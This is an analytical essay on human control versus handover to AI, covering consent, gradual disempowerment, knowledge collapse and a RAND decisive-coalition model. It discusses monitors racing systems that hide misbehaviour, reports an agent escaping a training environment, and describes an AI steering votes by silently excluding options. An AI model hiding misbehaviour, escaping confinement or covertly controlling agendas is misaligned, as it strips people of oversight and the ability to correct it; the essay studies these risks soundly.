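Teslo focuses on the futures that people in San Francisco regard as good, in which humans become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer steer. She spends little time on human extinction.

She objects partly because a small number of people are building superintelligence and nobody has asked the rest of the world, though a handover would bind everyone. She can't see at what point most of humanity would agree to it. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards, since a country could still hold elections but the winners would have little of importance to decide.

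She also worries about how people would stay useful to one another. The people she met treat the permanent loss of human jobs almost as a given, and she found hardly any satisfying answer to that question. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) relays the further points that a permanent transfer of authority could stop later generations from making their own choices, and that people who had given up oversight could not know whether the system was still serving them.

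These objections have different targets. A worldwide vote for AI rule would meet the objection about consent, at least for the people who voted yes, but it wouldn't bring democracy back. The worry about usefulness is about automation, because a human parliament could vote to automate every job and an AI ruler could reserve nursing and teaching for people. Someone worried mainly about usefulness should care at least as much about who does the work as about who governs.

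Teslo, quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth because, for the first time, a technology's stated goal is to reduce human agency. She adds that some of the people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. If she is right, even some of them have not fully consented to what they are building.

### Zhou's coalition of wills

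Zhou argues that nobody has a single will for an AI to serve. He describes every person, society and AI as a coalition of wills competing for control. A smoker who wants both to quit and to have a cigarette is a simple example. If Zhou is right, more knowledge and more time to think would not make a person's wishes consistent, and extrapolating what people would want, as Yudkowsky proposes, would not produce a single answer. Zhou concludes that perfect alignment is impossible.

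He also thinks that the conflict is often productive, and that a permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. He therefore refuses ("I do not consent") to trust any single force with authority over all these wills.

A result from voting theory, the Condorcet paradox, supports him in the case of groups. Suppose three officials rank three plans for a scarce vaccine, which would give it first to children, the elderly or hospital staff. The first official ranks the plans in that order. The second prefers the elderly, then hospital staff, then children. The third prefers hospital staff, then children, then the elderly. A majority of two to one prefers children to the elderly, the elderly to hospital staff, and hospital staff to children. Each official's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular, so no AI could find a plan that a majority prefers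 to both of the others.

Still, the three officials can settle the matter by drawing lots, letting the chair decide, or taking turns from year to year. The paradox shows that any settlement of this kind is partly arbitrary, so the losers have a good reason to want another chance later. This makes Zhou's argument strongest against the version of handover that Alexander calls God. It is weaker against an AI that only prevents wars and plagues, because people could still argue about everything else. Imperfect alignment can't be the whole objection, since no human government is perfectly aligned with its citizens either. Zhou also needs to argue that people can get rid of a government.

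Zhou came to the subject through smaller losses. At a conference he noticed that Claude had evidently written every slide. A friend used Claude to set a world record in the computer-assisted speedrunning of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never run. Zhou found that Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 could often identify him as the author of a conversation from as few as ten or twelve messages. He took some pride in this, because he had built that voice himself. He now hears Claude's voice in videos, emails and articles by people who used to have their own. His remark that the only future worth building "allows us to perfect ourselves" is about this kind of loss, which would still be a loss if no AI ever held public office.

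### Do machines need people to notice their errors?

Teslo and Zhou draw on three easily confused claims: machines need people to notice their errors, deciding has value in itself, and nobody may give away another person's say in decisions. A person can accept any one of them without the others, and Alexander's picture of the state as a service provider suggests a different reply to each.

A defender of that picture can answer the claim about errors by saying that checking is a service too, and that people should use the best checker available. Suppose a ministry's AI decides 100,000 claims for vaccine injuries and gets 1,000 of them wrong. A second AI reviews every decision and catches 950 of the errors. Human reviewers who catch 20 of the remaining 50 help 20 people whom no machine would have helped, but if they catch only errors that the second AI has already found, they add nothing, however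 skilled they are. Human checkers are therefore valuable only if they catch errors that machines miss, and nobody can promise that they always will.

Some errors remain even if every machine works as designed. The AI may apply the rules correctly to all 100,000 claims while the rules leave out an injury that the public thinks deserves compensation. A second AI checking the decisions against the same rules would approve them all. An AI could run surveys to find the gap, but it would be relying on people to notice it. This is a good reason to keep asking people what they want, but a weaker reason to give them a veto, because a government can listen to complaints without being bound by them.

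In *The Machine Stops* (1909), the English novelist E. M. Forster imagined what would happen if the system for correcting faults failed as well. People live alone in identical underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food and music, and they talk to each other through screens. Kuno warns his mother, Vashti, that the Machine is stopping. The music develops strange noises, the bathwater starts to smell, and beds fail to appear. People complain about each fault and then get used to it. Eventually the authorities admit that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the rest of the Machine, needs repair itself. The Machine's designers left full instructions, but each of their successors learned only a part, so nobody alive understands the whole. The Machine stops, and almost everyone who depends on it dies.

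Forster assumes a single system with no spare, whose repair equipment can fail along with the rest. The Machine doesn't have to be malicious, and nobody has to seize power. But a story can't show how likely such a failure is. If a system had a 1% chance each year of a breakdown it couldn't repair, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. To get that below 5%, the yearly chance would have to be under about 0.05%. Nobody has the decades of experience needed to estimate the real figure for AI.

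The story also leaves open whether skilled people could have saved the Machine. If AI systems have redesigned themselves many times, even a society full of engineers might be unable to repair them. A second, independent Machine might have helped Vashti more than engineering training.

Forster's society runs out of time to relearn what it has forgotten, but Asimov imagined a recovery in *The Feeling of Power* (1958), set during a long war in which computers do all the arithmetic. Myron Aub, a lowly technician who rebuilds ancient computers as a hobby, works out from them how to multiply on paper. He astonishes a general and a congressman by multiplying 17 by 23 without a machine. The government starts a large research project, and a general sees that the army could replace the computers in missiles with human pilots who can calculate, because the pilots are more expendable. Aub kills himself.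 At his funeral his superior, Shuman, reflects with pleasure that he knows nine times seven without a computer.

Aub succeeds because long multiplication has only a few rules and an old calculating machine carries them out where he can see them. An engineer can't learn a method by inspecting a large language model in the same way, because its abilities are spread over billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The story therefore gives little reason to expect that people could recover a harder skill from the machines that had taken it over. It also complicates the case for humans deciding, since its generals and politicians had the final say all along and used it to put people in missiles.

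### Does deciding have value in itself?

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill asked what people would become under a good despot who saw everything and governed well. Mill thought they would become passive. People who can't affect public affairs have little reason to think about them, so their minds and their concern for others would narrow.

Mill's argument for letting people decide is that deciding develops their abilities. A service provider could try to develop the same abilities in other ways, such as setting people hard problems, teaching them to debate and letting them run their towns. This reply to Mill fails only if people need real stakes to develop these abilities, which is plausible but unproven. Someone who believes that deciding has value in itself would also claim that something would be missing even if these substitutes worked perfectly.

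Some experimental evidence suggests that people value making decisions apart from the results. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz let participants keep a decision or delegate it to another person. The same participants later priced the lotteries that the two options amounted to, with no decision rights attached. Most had kept control in cases where delegating would have given them the more valuable lottery, so they had in effect paid to decide. The stakes were small, and a preference for control doesn't prove that control is good for people. But a provider that claims to give people what they want should take that preference into account.

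The best-known story on this point is Scott Alexander's *The Whispering Earring* (2012), in which a magical earring gives its wearer advice that always turns out better than the wearer's own ideas. It starts by telling every new wearer to take it off. If they keep it on, it advises them only on important choices at first, then on breakfast and bedtime, and eventually on each muscle movement. Wearers are successful and much loved, and none has ever regretted taking its advice. But the priests who prepare their bodies after death find that the parts of the brain used for reasoning have wasted away and those used for reflexes have grown.

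The earring in Alexander's story makes no mistakes that a human could catch, which removes the usual reason for keeping a human in charge. A reader who still thinks the wearers have lost something must believe that a good life takes more than good choices. But the story doesn't isolate that belief perfectly, because the earring also tells people to remove it. If the earring is always right, then wearing it is bad for them by its own standard, and a service-provider theorist can agree. On that reading, a good adviser would advise less or refuse to be worn.

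The story also assumes that taking good advice makes the mind wither, but whether this happens with AI is a question for experiments. And the earring governs only its wearer. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates agency over one's own life from the wider question of human disempowerment. People might still choose their work, partners and religion under an AI government, or consult something like the earring about all three under a human one.

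The distinction helps the service provider more than its critics usually admit. In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If deciding is valuable because a person's own choice makes a difference, most people would lose almost nothing by giving up national decisions. The value has to come from something people share, such as standing as equals under rules they can change together. Many people care about this, as national independence movements show when they accept worse government from their own politicians. A defender of a handover may answer that these movements wanted freedom from rule by other people, and that nobody has yet had to compare that with rule by a machine that has no nation.

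### May anyone give away other people's say?

If authority over a society belongs to all its members, then a company, a president or even a majority may lack the right to give it away permanently. This claim about consent applies even if the AI has no faults, and regardless of how much people enjoy deciding.

One reply is that no government has ever had everyone's consent. People are born under constitutions they did not choose and must obey laws they voted against. If one person's refusal were enough to block a handover to AI, it would also be enough to block any tax. A defender of AI government could add that a large majority might one day vote for it after a fair debate.

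The difference is that outvoted citizens can try again. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, because the sale uses freedom to give up all later freedom. Thomas Jefferson applied a similar idea to whole generations in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living and calculated from mortality tables that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. About 130 million people are born each year, so within a decade more than a billion people would be living under a permanent handover they had never voted on.

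Some societies bind their descendants. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or human dignity, and few people think this wrongs Germans who are not yet born. But that clause protects later majorities' power to decide, which a permanent handover would take away. The argument from consent therefore still holds against the service-provider reply, provided that the handover is permanent. It gives no reason to object to an AI government that people can dismiss after five years.

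Williams says handover is extremely unpopular with the general public, so a worldwide vote now would probably fail. This strengthens Teslo's complaint about the builders. It doesn't settle the question of principle, because opinion may change, and even 90% support would leave more than 800 million people who had not agreed.

Human control can also bind later generations. A piece from Forethought argues that if people do hand over to AI, they should choose systems that reason carefully about philosophy and act on their conclusions, even when these differ from current practice. Its author is very worried that AI could lock in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans. People in 2026 surely hold some beliefs that will look terrible in 200 years, as the defence of slavery does now. Yet societies abolished slavery under human government, partly because people who had lost earlier arguments could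 keep arguing. A reflective AI might correct such beliefs sooner, but people would have to take its more surprising conclusions on trust.

Refusing a handover also has victims who never agreed to it. If an AI government would cure diseases decades earlier, some patients would die in the meantime so that other people could keep governing themselves. The survivors could at least reverse the refusal later. How much weight to give the patients who would die is itself a choice of goals, and the argument from consent addresses only who should make that choice.

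### How people would keep the final say

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), an essay that an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, describes three abilities that help a society to develop AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and capability restraint is the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. Plans for keeping humans in charge usually need all three.

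One such plan, proposed by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is for aligned AI systems to monitor the others. As Mowshowitz describes it, the aligned systems would stay more capable than the misaligned ones and use this lead to keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Barak illustrates the plan with invented graphs. He thinks that on the current path people would quickly lose control.

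The speed of progress matters because monitors have to keep up with the systems they watch. Suppose monitors can at first catch misbehaviour four times as hard to detect as anything existing systems attempt. If the systems' ability to hide doubles every four months and the monitors' ability to catch them doubles every six, the margin halves each year and is gone after two years. If a rule slowed the systems to one doubling every six months, the margin would stay the same. The plan therefore needs a cap on progress, which Barak doesn't yet know how to set.

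Amodei (2026), the chief executive accused of favouring a handover, also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He expected progress to still seem fast and urged people to use the time well.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. It gives human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor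 what the models do.

A limit of this kind would depend on how well people understand AI. If they get better at it, they can safely allow more capable systems, but the limit should come down if they lose the skill. A company that wanted a higher limit would then have a commercial reason to train people.

The proposed measure doesn't fit that purpose very well. OpenAI wants to track progress by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is the nth root of 1/(p₁p₂…pₙ). A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is useful for comparing one model with another. But Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people did worse than even a small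 version of GPT-3. By this measure AI passed humans years ago, when people could still oversee it without much trouble, so perplexity alone can't be used to tell when people are no longer able to oversee AI.

Constantin points out that the proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check on companies and what would happen to one that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal as a written rule, though OpenAI has shown some restraint in practice. Constantin reports that the company suspended the training and testing of its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a training environment, and that OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors as a result.

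OpenAI has also tried to build this aim into its models' behaviour. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants its models to act, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised it around five values. One is human agency, and the others are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

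These values can conflict. If a tired minister asks a model to choose the vaccine plan and stop bothering her with options, faithfulness to her instruction favours choosing, while concern for human agency may favour returning the decision to her with a clear summary. OpenAI justifies the change by saying that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The model would therefore often have to settle such conflicts itself. A well-trained model could do a lot to keep its users thinking, but its values can't replace people's power to correct it, which they would need most if the training had failed.

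Governments have begun to state the principle too. The political journalist Self reports in *Burnham* (2026) that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants nations to adopt the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

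Burnham says "always", unlike people who want human control only until AI has proved itself. But the principle does not define control, so a government in which ministers sign whatever the AI drafts could claim to respect it. Burnham also lacks the tools to guarantee human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

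Mowshowitz passes on a more modest request from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, that companies report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would not keep anyone in control, but officials can't enforce a limit on automation if they don't know how close companies are to it.

### Mowshowitz's objection and the option of not building

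Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, shares the aim of these plans but thinks none of them would work. He praises OpenAI's statement but writes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He argues that strong forces would push towards a handover as soon as superintelligence existed, and that the known alternatives would then look even worse.

Suppose ten governments and companies have aligned superintelligence and agree to let people make the final decisions. Each has a reason to cheat, because human review is slow and a rival that drops it will move faster. If each has a 2% chance per year of giving in, the chance that all ten hold out for 20 years is about 2%. If inspections and penalties cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance that all ten hold out rises to about 82%. So the incentive to cheat doesn't prove that human control is impossible, but a plan to keep it needs enforcement as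 well as good intentions.

The one exception Mowshowitz allows is not to build superintelligence. A ban would also fail if one party broke it, but it may be easier to maintain than an agreement on human control. Anyone who breaks a ban has to build a system that doesn't yet exist, using large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can look for both. Once every ministry has a superintelligent adviser, an official can break an agreement on human control by no longer disagreeing with the adviser, which satellites can't detect.

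In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) denies that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, is inevitable. He proposes ways to prevent anyone from building it, including limits on the computing power that developers may use. Such limits are comparatively easy to verify, but they need regular tightening because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

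A different objection is that a successful pause would be a disaster. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. On this account, fast progress depends on a wave of investment, and investors would pull out if governments imposed a pause. AI would then advance only through slow improvements in computer chips, and the effort to develop superintelligence might never recover.

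This is a useful warning against calling any pause temporary without a plan for ending it. The claim that the chance would be lost for good is much less convincing. AI research has recovered from two long funding slumps since the 1970s, and knowledge of how to build today's models would survive a fall in share prices. If the delay lasted 30 years, the world would lose the lives AI could have saved and the progress it could have brought in that time, which is a great deal. But the delay would not end humanity's chance of a good future, as extinction would and a permanent handover might.

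In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed writing the option of not building into US law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its most disputed part would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, because a law that waited for superintelligence to appear would come too late. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems that people already use. The bill would bind only those within reach of American law, so it would need matching laws abroad or a treaty to give the stability that Mowshowitz finds missing elsewhere.

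The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, only on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Under that ban, companies could still make better AI as long as people directed the work, and regulators would have to decide how much direction is enough. That would be hard to decide at Anthropic, where Claude already leads part of the research under human supervision.

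## The case that humans lose control gradually, without choosing to

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control of their societies without anyone deciding it, whereas supporters and opponents of a handover both treat it as a decision. AI doesn't have to improve suddenly. Companies, ministries and households replace people with AI wherever it does a job better or more cheaply, and each replacement makes sense to whoever chooses it. Together, the replacements leave humans with too little influence to regain control. AI systems that faithfully follow instructions would not prevent this, because the incentives of the people and organisations giving the instructions drive the process.

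### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. A health ministry that needs nurses has to pay them, and has to listen if they refuse an order. If machines did the nurses' work, the ministry could still treat people well, but it would have less need to. No society has yet been able to do without human work, so this dependence is easy to overlook.

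Most people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies profit by making those things. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending was about 70% of American economic output, and pay for work had stayed near 60% of output for over a century. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, workers moved to other tasks, but AI may be able to do those too. Companies would then have less reason to pay people and, as people's share of spending fell, less reason to make what people want. Faster rivals would outcompete a company that kept humans in charge of its purchases and investments.

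People might not feel poor while this happened. Suppose people start with all the income in an economy. Their income then doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, mostly because AI-run companies buy chips and electricity from one another. People are twice as rich but have only a tenth of the total income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford basic necessities.

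Culture has had a similar protection, because ideas have needed people to spread them. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems now write songs, news and arguments, and they may become a growing part of the audience too. Ideas could then spread because machines pass them on easily, whether or not those ideas do people any good. An early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data for later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. Sydney did little harm, and people still did the posting, so it is only weak evidence of what a culture run by machines would be like.

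Governments have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government that lives on the profits of AI with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. AI could also replace the police officers and officials who might have refused an order. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained one, so the result may depend a lot on how strong a country's institutions are before the new money arrives.

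Some critics reject the premise that institutions serve people, because they have often served them badly. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had little independent influence after accounting for the wishes of the wealthy and organised interests. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they claim only some degree of alignment between institutions and people, and take no position on whether institutions are just. That is enough for their argument, which requires only that things could get worse. If votes already count for little, people rely even more on being needed as workers and taxpayers. The objection is a stronger reason to doubt that today's institutions will step in before it is too late than to reject the argument itself.

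### How one loss leads to another

An obvious remedy is to use one institution to repair another. If AI takes most jobs, for example, parliament could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could still buy what they want, but they would depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since the economy would then serve people only if the government did.

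Protecting people's control over one part of society can weaken their control over another. If citizens ask the government to control harmful AI-made media, the government gains power over what they read about it. If voters get more direct power instead, policy depends more on what the media persuade them to believe. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence both the government and the media, as tobacco companies did for decades, and get rules that let them replace more people.

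But these connections can also protect people. A prosperous public can pay for independent newspapers. These can expose a bad minister, whose successor may then regulate companies better. Kulveit and colleagues show convincingly that losses can spread from one institution to another. Their argument that losses would spread faster than people could repair them is less convincing, and relies mainly on competition. A country that accepts slower decisions to keep humans in its ministries and armies may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and to work only if countries coordinate.

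### Where skill enters the loop

Skills can start to decline before AI takes over a task. A student has little reason to spend six years learning to evaluate vaccine trials if AI will probably do that work by the time they graduate, and a ministry has little reason to pay for the training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Even if AI turns out worse at the work than expected, the ministry may have to use it because too few people have trained.

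*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes the loss of skill central to the process. Sahoo imagines governments in about 2049 that use very capable AI to allocate money and staff. AI-run media draw attention to visible emergencies, so officials feel pressure to act fast. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, and officials skip it more often. Each time they do, the institution gets less practice at judging for itself, which makes it more sensible to delegate the next decision. Eventually nobody has the expertise or the standing to contest what the AI recommends. People still vote and ministers still approve budgets, but neither makes much difference.

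An institution could keep a legal power but lose the ability to use it. Suppose a ministry has 40 officials who each judge 50 difficult cases a year, just enough to stay in practice. If it delegates 90% of the 2,000 cases to AI, the remaining 200 are enough to keep only four officials in practice. If the ministry later has to withdraw the AI system, those four would need ten years to get through one year's cases.

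Sahoo calls the institutional part of this process a "capacity cascade". Emergencies use up money and expert staff, so analysts who could have foreseen a slow-building problem work on the latest crisis instead, or leave. Once expertise falls below a critical level, a government won't pay to rebuild it while AI is cheaper. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity reached the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. It took 25 to 35 years when people had formal ways to contest decisions and the government had to give high-impact problems a minimum amount of attention.

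Those dates depend on the equations Sahoo chose, and no real ministry supplied the data. The simulations show that procedures for contesting decisions can fail if nobody maintains the skill to use them, but they can't predict when. The chain also depends on delegation weakening judgement, which researchers have begun to test in individuals. Even if it does, a government can pay for practice that it doesn't strictly need. Sahoo recommends something like this, protecting budgets for long-term institutions and reserving some major decisions for human deliberation, even where AI would decide faster.

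### When good advice reduces shared knowledge

Sahoo's officials delegate partly because they are under pressure. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people cause a similar decline by responding sensibly to good advice. The model divides knowledge into general and specific. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge about her patient. When she studies a difficult case, she learns about both.

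A doctor's reward comes mostly from treating her own patient, while any general knowledge she adds mostly benefits other doctors. If an AI system tells her what the patient needs, she has less reason to study the case, and other doctors lose what she would have found out. A summary from the MIT Stone Center gives the example of a programmer who fixes a rare bug. The programmer gains mainly from the fix, while explaining it on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, mostly helps strangers.

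The basic model makes four strong assumptions:

- Specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.
- Each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own decisions, so they ignore it when choosing how much to learn.
- AI supplies only specific knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date, for instance when new diseases appear.

The first assumption explains how better advice can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a treatment works only if the doctor is right about both the disease and the patient. At first she is right about the disease 90% of the time and about the patient 70% of the time, so 63% of treatments work. AI raises her accuracy about the patient to 95%, and the success rate rises to about 86%. If doctors then save effort by studying less, and general knowledge declines until they are right about the disease only 60% of the time, the success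 rate drops to 57%, which is lower than before they had AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge by its precision, X, which is higher when the community's best estimate has a smaller expected error. If this year's learning adds L to the stock, and the world changes by an amount d, next year's stock is given by

1/X(next year) = 1/(X + L) + d.

With d = 0.1, a stock of 5 stays at 5 as long as people add 5 each year. If AI leads them to add only 2, the stock falls to about 4.1 after a year and eventually settles near 3.6. In the full model it falls further, because general knowledge makes learning about a particular case more useful, so people have even less reason to learn as the stock shrinks.

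Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to that loss of reward, a measure economists call an elasticity. At an elasticity of 5, a 10% fall in the benefit of a little more learning cuts learning by about 41%, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. At an elasticity of 1, the same fall cuts learning by 10%. In the basic model, an elasticity of 4 is the dividing line between a decline that stops and one that continues.

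Below 4, more accurate AI reduces shared knowledge, but some survives at any given level of accuracy. Above 4, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a high level of it, while one that starts with less loses all of it over time. More accurate AI raises the amount a community needs to start with, and beyond a critical accuracy no amount is enough, which Acemoglu and colleagues call complete collapse.

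More accurate AI starts to reduce welfare before that point. At first, it can make people better off, because better advice outweighs the loss of shared general knowledge. But each further improvement in advice helps less, and each further loss of that knowledge hurts more as the knowledge becomes scarce. Under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare therefore peaks at some limited level of accuracy and then declines.

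The best accuracy may be close to the accuracy that causes complete collapse, which would leave a regulator who aimed for it little room for error. In the paper's formulas, for very large communities with an elasticity E above 4, the best accuracy is E/(1 + E) of the accuracy that causes complete collapse. That is always more than 80%, and about 83% at an elasticity of 5.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could deliberately make AI advice less precise. If shared knowledge had already fallen too far, regulators would first suspend the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then allow it again with a permanent cap on its precision. A health minister seems unlikely to do this, because patients who needed the better advice would suffer at once, and the benefit would go mostly to later patients whom nobody could identify. Another remedy is to improve how people pool what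 they learn, for example through open databases and professional networks. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, without denying anyone better advice.

That result applies to pooling what humans learn, but a single AI system that summarises everything may not have the same effect. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing several specialised AI systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

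*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the collapse model on several points, including that its remedy is politically infeasible. The most important criticism is that the model's result depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. Acemoglu and colleagues point to falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia where ChatGPT can replace them. This is evidence that people contribute less when AI answers their questions, but it doesn't show that the elasticity exceeds 4. The elasticity could also differ between professions. Doctors have to complete years of training whatever AI can do, so they may cut back less than hobbyists.

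The critique also challenges the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension of the model, general knowledge no longer collapses completely, though more accurate AI advice still reduces the stock of it. They expect AI to add most where a machine can check the results, as in games or formal proofs, which a program can check step by step. AI solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, so the basic model describes mathematics poorly. It may fit medicine or public policy better, since checking is slow there. Even so, the model treats any available general knowledge as useful and doesn't account for whether people understand what machines have added.

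Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each generation consists of identical people who choose once how much to learn, and then the next generation replaces them. In a real hospital, older doctors who learned their profession before AI can teach younger ones. This should slow a decline and might prevent one, provided the younger doctors learn enough to teach the generation after them.

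### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way for a government to measure whether it is losing control. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* bases this method on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They published the paper through RAND, an American nonprofit that researches public policy.

Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. They track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are humans and how many are AI systems.

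Suppose a five-person vaccine committee decides by majority. Any three members are enough to decide, and there are 10 ways to choose them, so the committee has 10 minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows what happens when the ministry also gives voting seats to AI systems.

| Seats | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
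| 5 humans, 4 AI | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 humans, 5 AI | 6 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 humans, 6 AI | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

With four AI seats, the five humans still have a majority, but they can decide without AI support only if they all agree. With five AI seats, they cannot decide alone even when united. With six, the AI systems can decide without any human. The number of minimal coalitions rises at every step while human power falls, so a ministry that looked only at that number, and not at who belongs to the coalitions, would be misled.

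The table treats each AI system as an independent voter. If the four AI members are copies of one model and always vote together, they need to persuade only one human to win. If there are six copies, that one model decides every vote.

Moon and Boudreaux call adding AI members "AI enfranchisement". Humans can also lose power through disenfranchisement, when an organisation removes them from a decision. If the ministry cut its original committee from five people to three, any two of them could decide, and there would be only three minimal coalitions. Those coalitions would still be entirely human, but fewer people would have a say.

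The remaining pathway, AI agenda control, doesn't change who holds the seats. Suppose the five humans have to decide who gets a scarce vaccine first, and their majority preferences are circular, as in the Condorcet paradox. They prefer children to the elderly by 3 to 2, the elderly to hospital staff by 4 to 1, and hospital staff to children by 3 to 2. An AI system without a vote prepares a shortlist of two plans. Children win if it leaves out hospital staff, the elderly win if it leaves out children, and hospital staff win if it leaves out the elderly.

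The AI can therefore pick the winner by picking which plan to leave out. All 10 minimal coalitions are still human, and every vote is free and fair. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this mechanism the most subtle because people may never learn which options the AI excluded. Civil servants have long had the same power over ministers. A committee can limit this power by letting members add their own plans, but only if they know enough to think of any. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before asking an AI model because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

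In the formal model's end state, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) calls a rule "oligarchic" if the winning coalitions are exactly one group and every larger group that contains it. If that group has one member, the rule is dictatorial. Both terms apply whether or not the rulers are human. A committee of five people that required unanimity would also have only one minimal coalition, with a veto for each person and no AI involved. So a single minimal coalition is a sign of AI control only if its members are AI systems, or humans who follow an AI's shortlist.

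The model describes an end state that a society could reach, but doesn't include a date or a probability. Boudreaux argues separately that this state would be hard to leave, because the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive. These claims about societies are plausible, but the mathematics doesn't prove them. RAND also advises organisations to check that they could still restore human decision-making.

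### Could owners and voters defend themselves?

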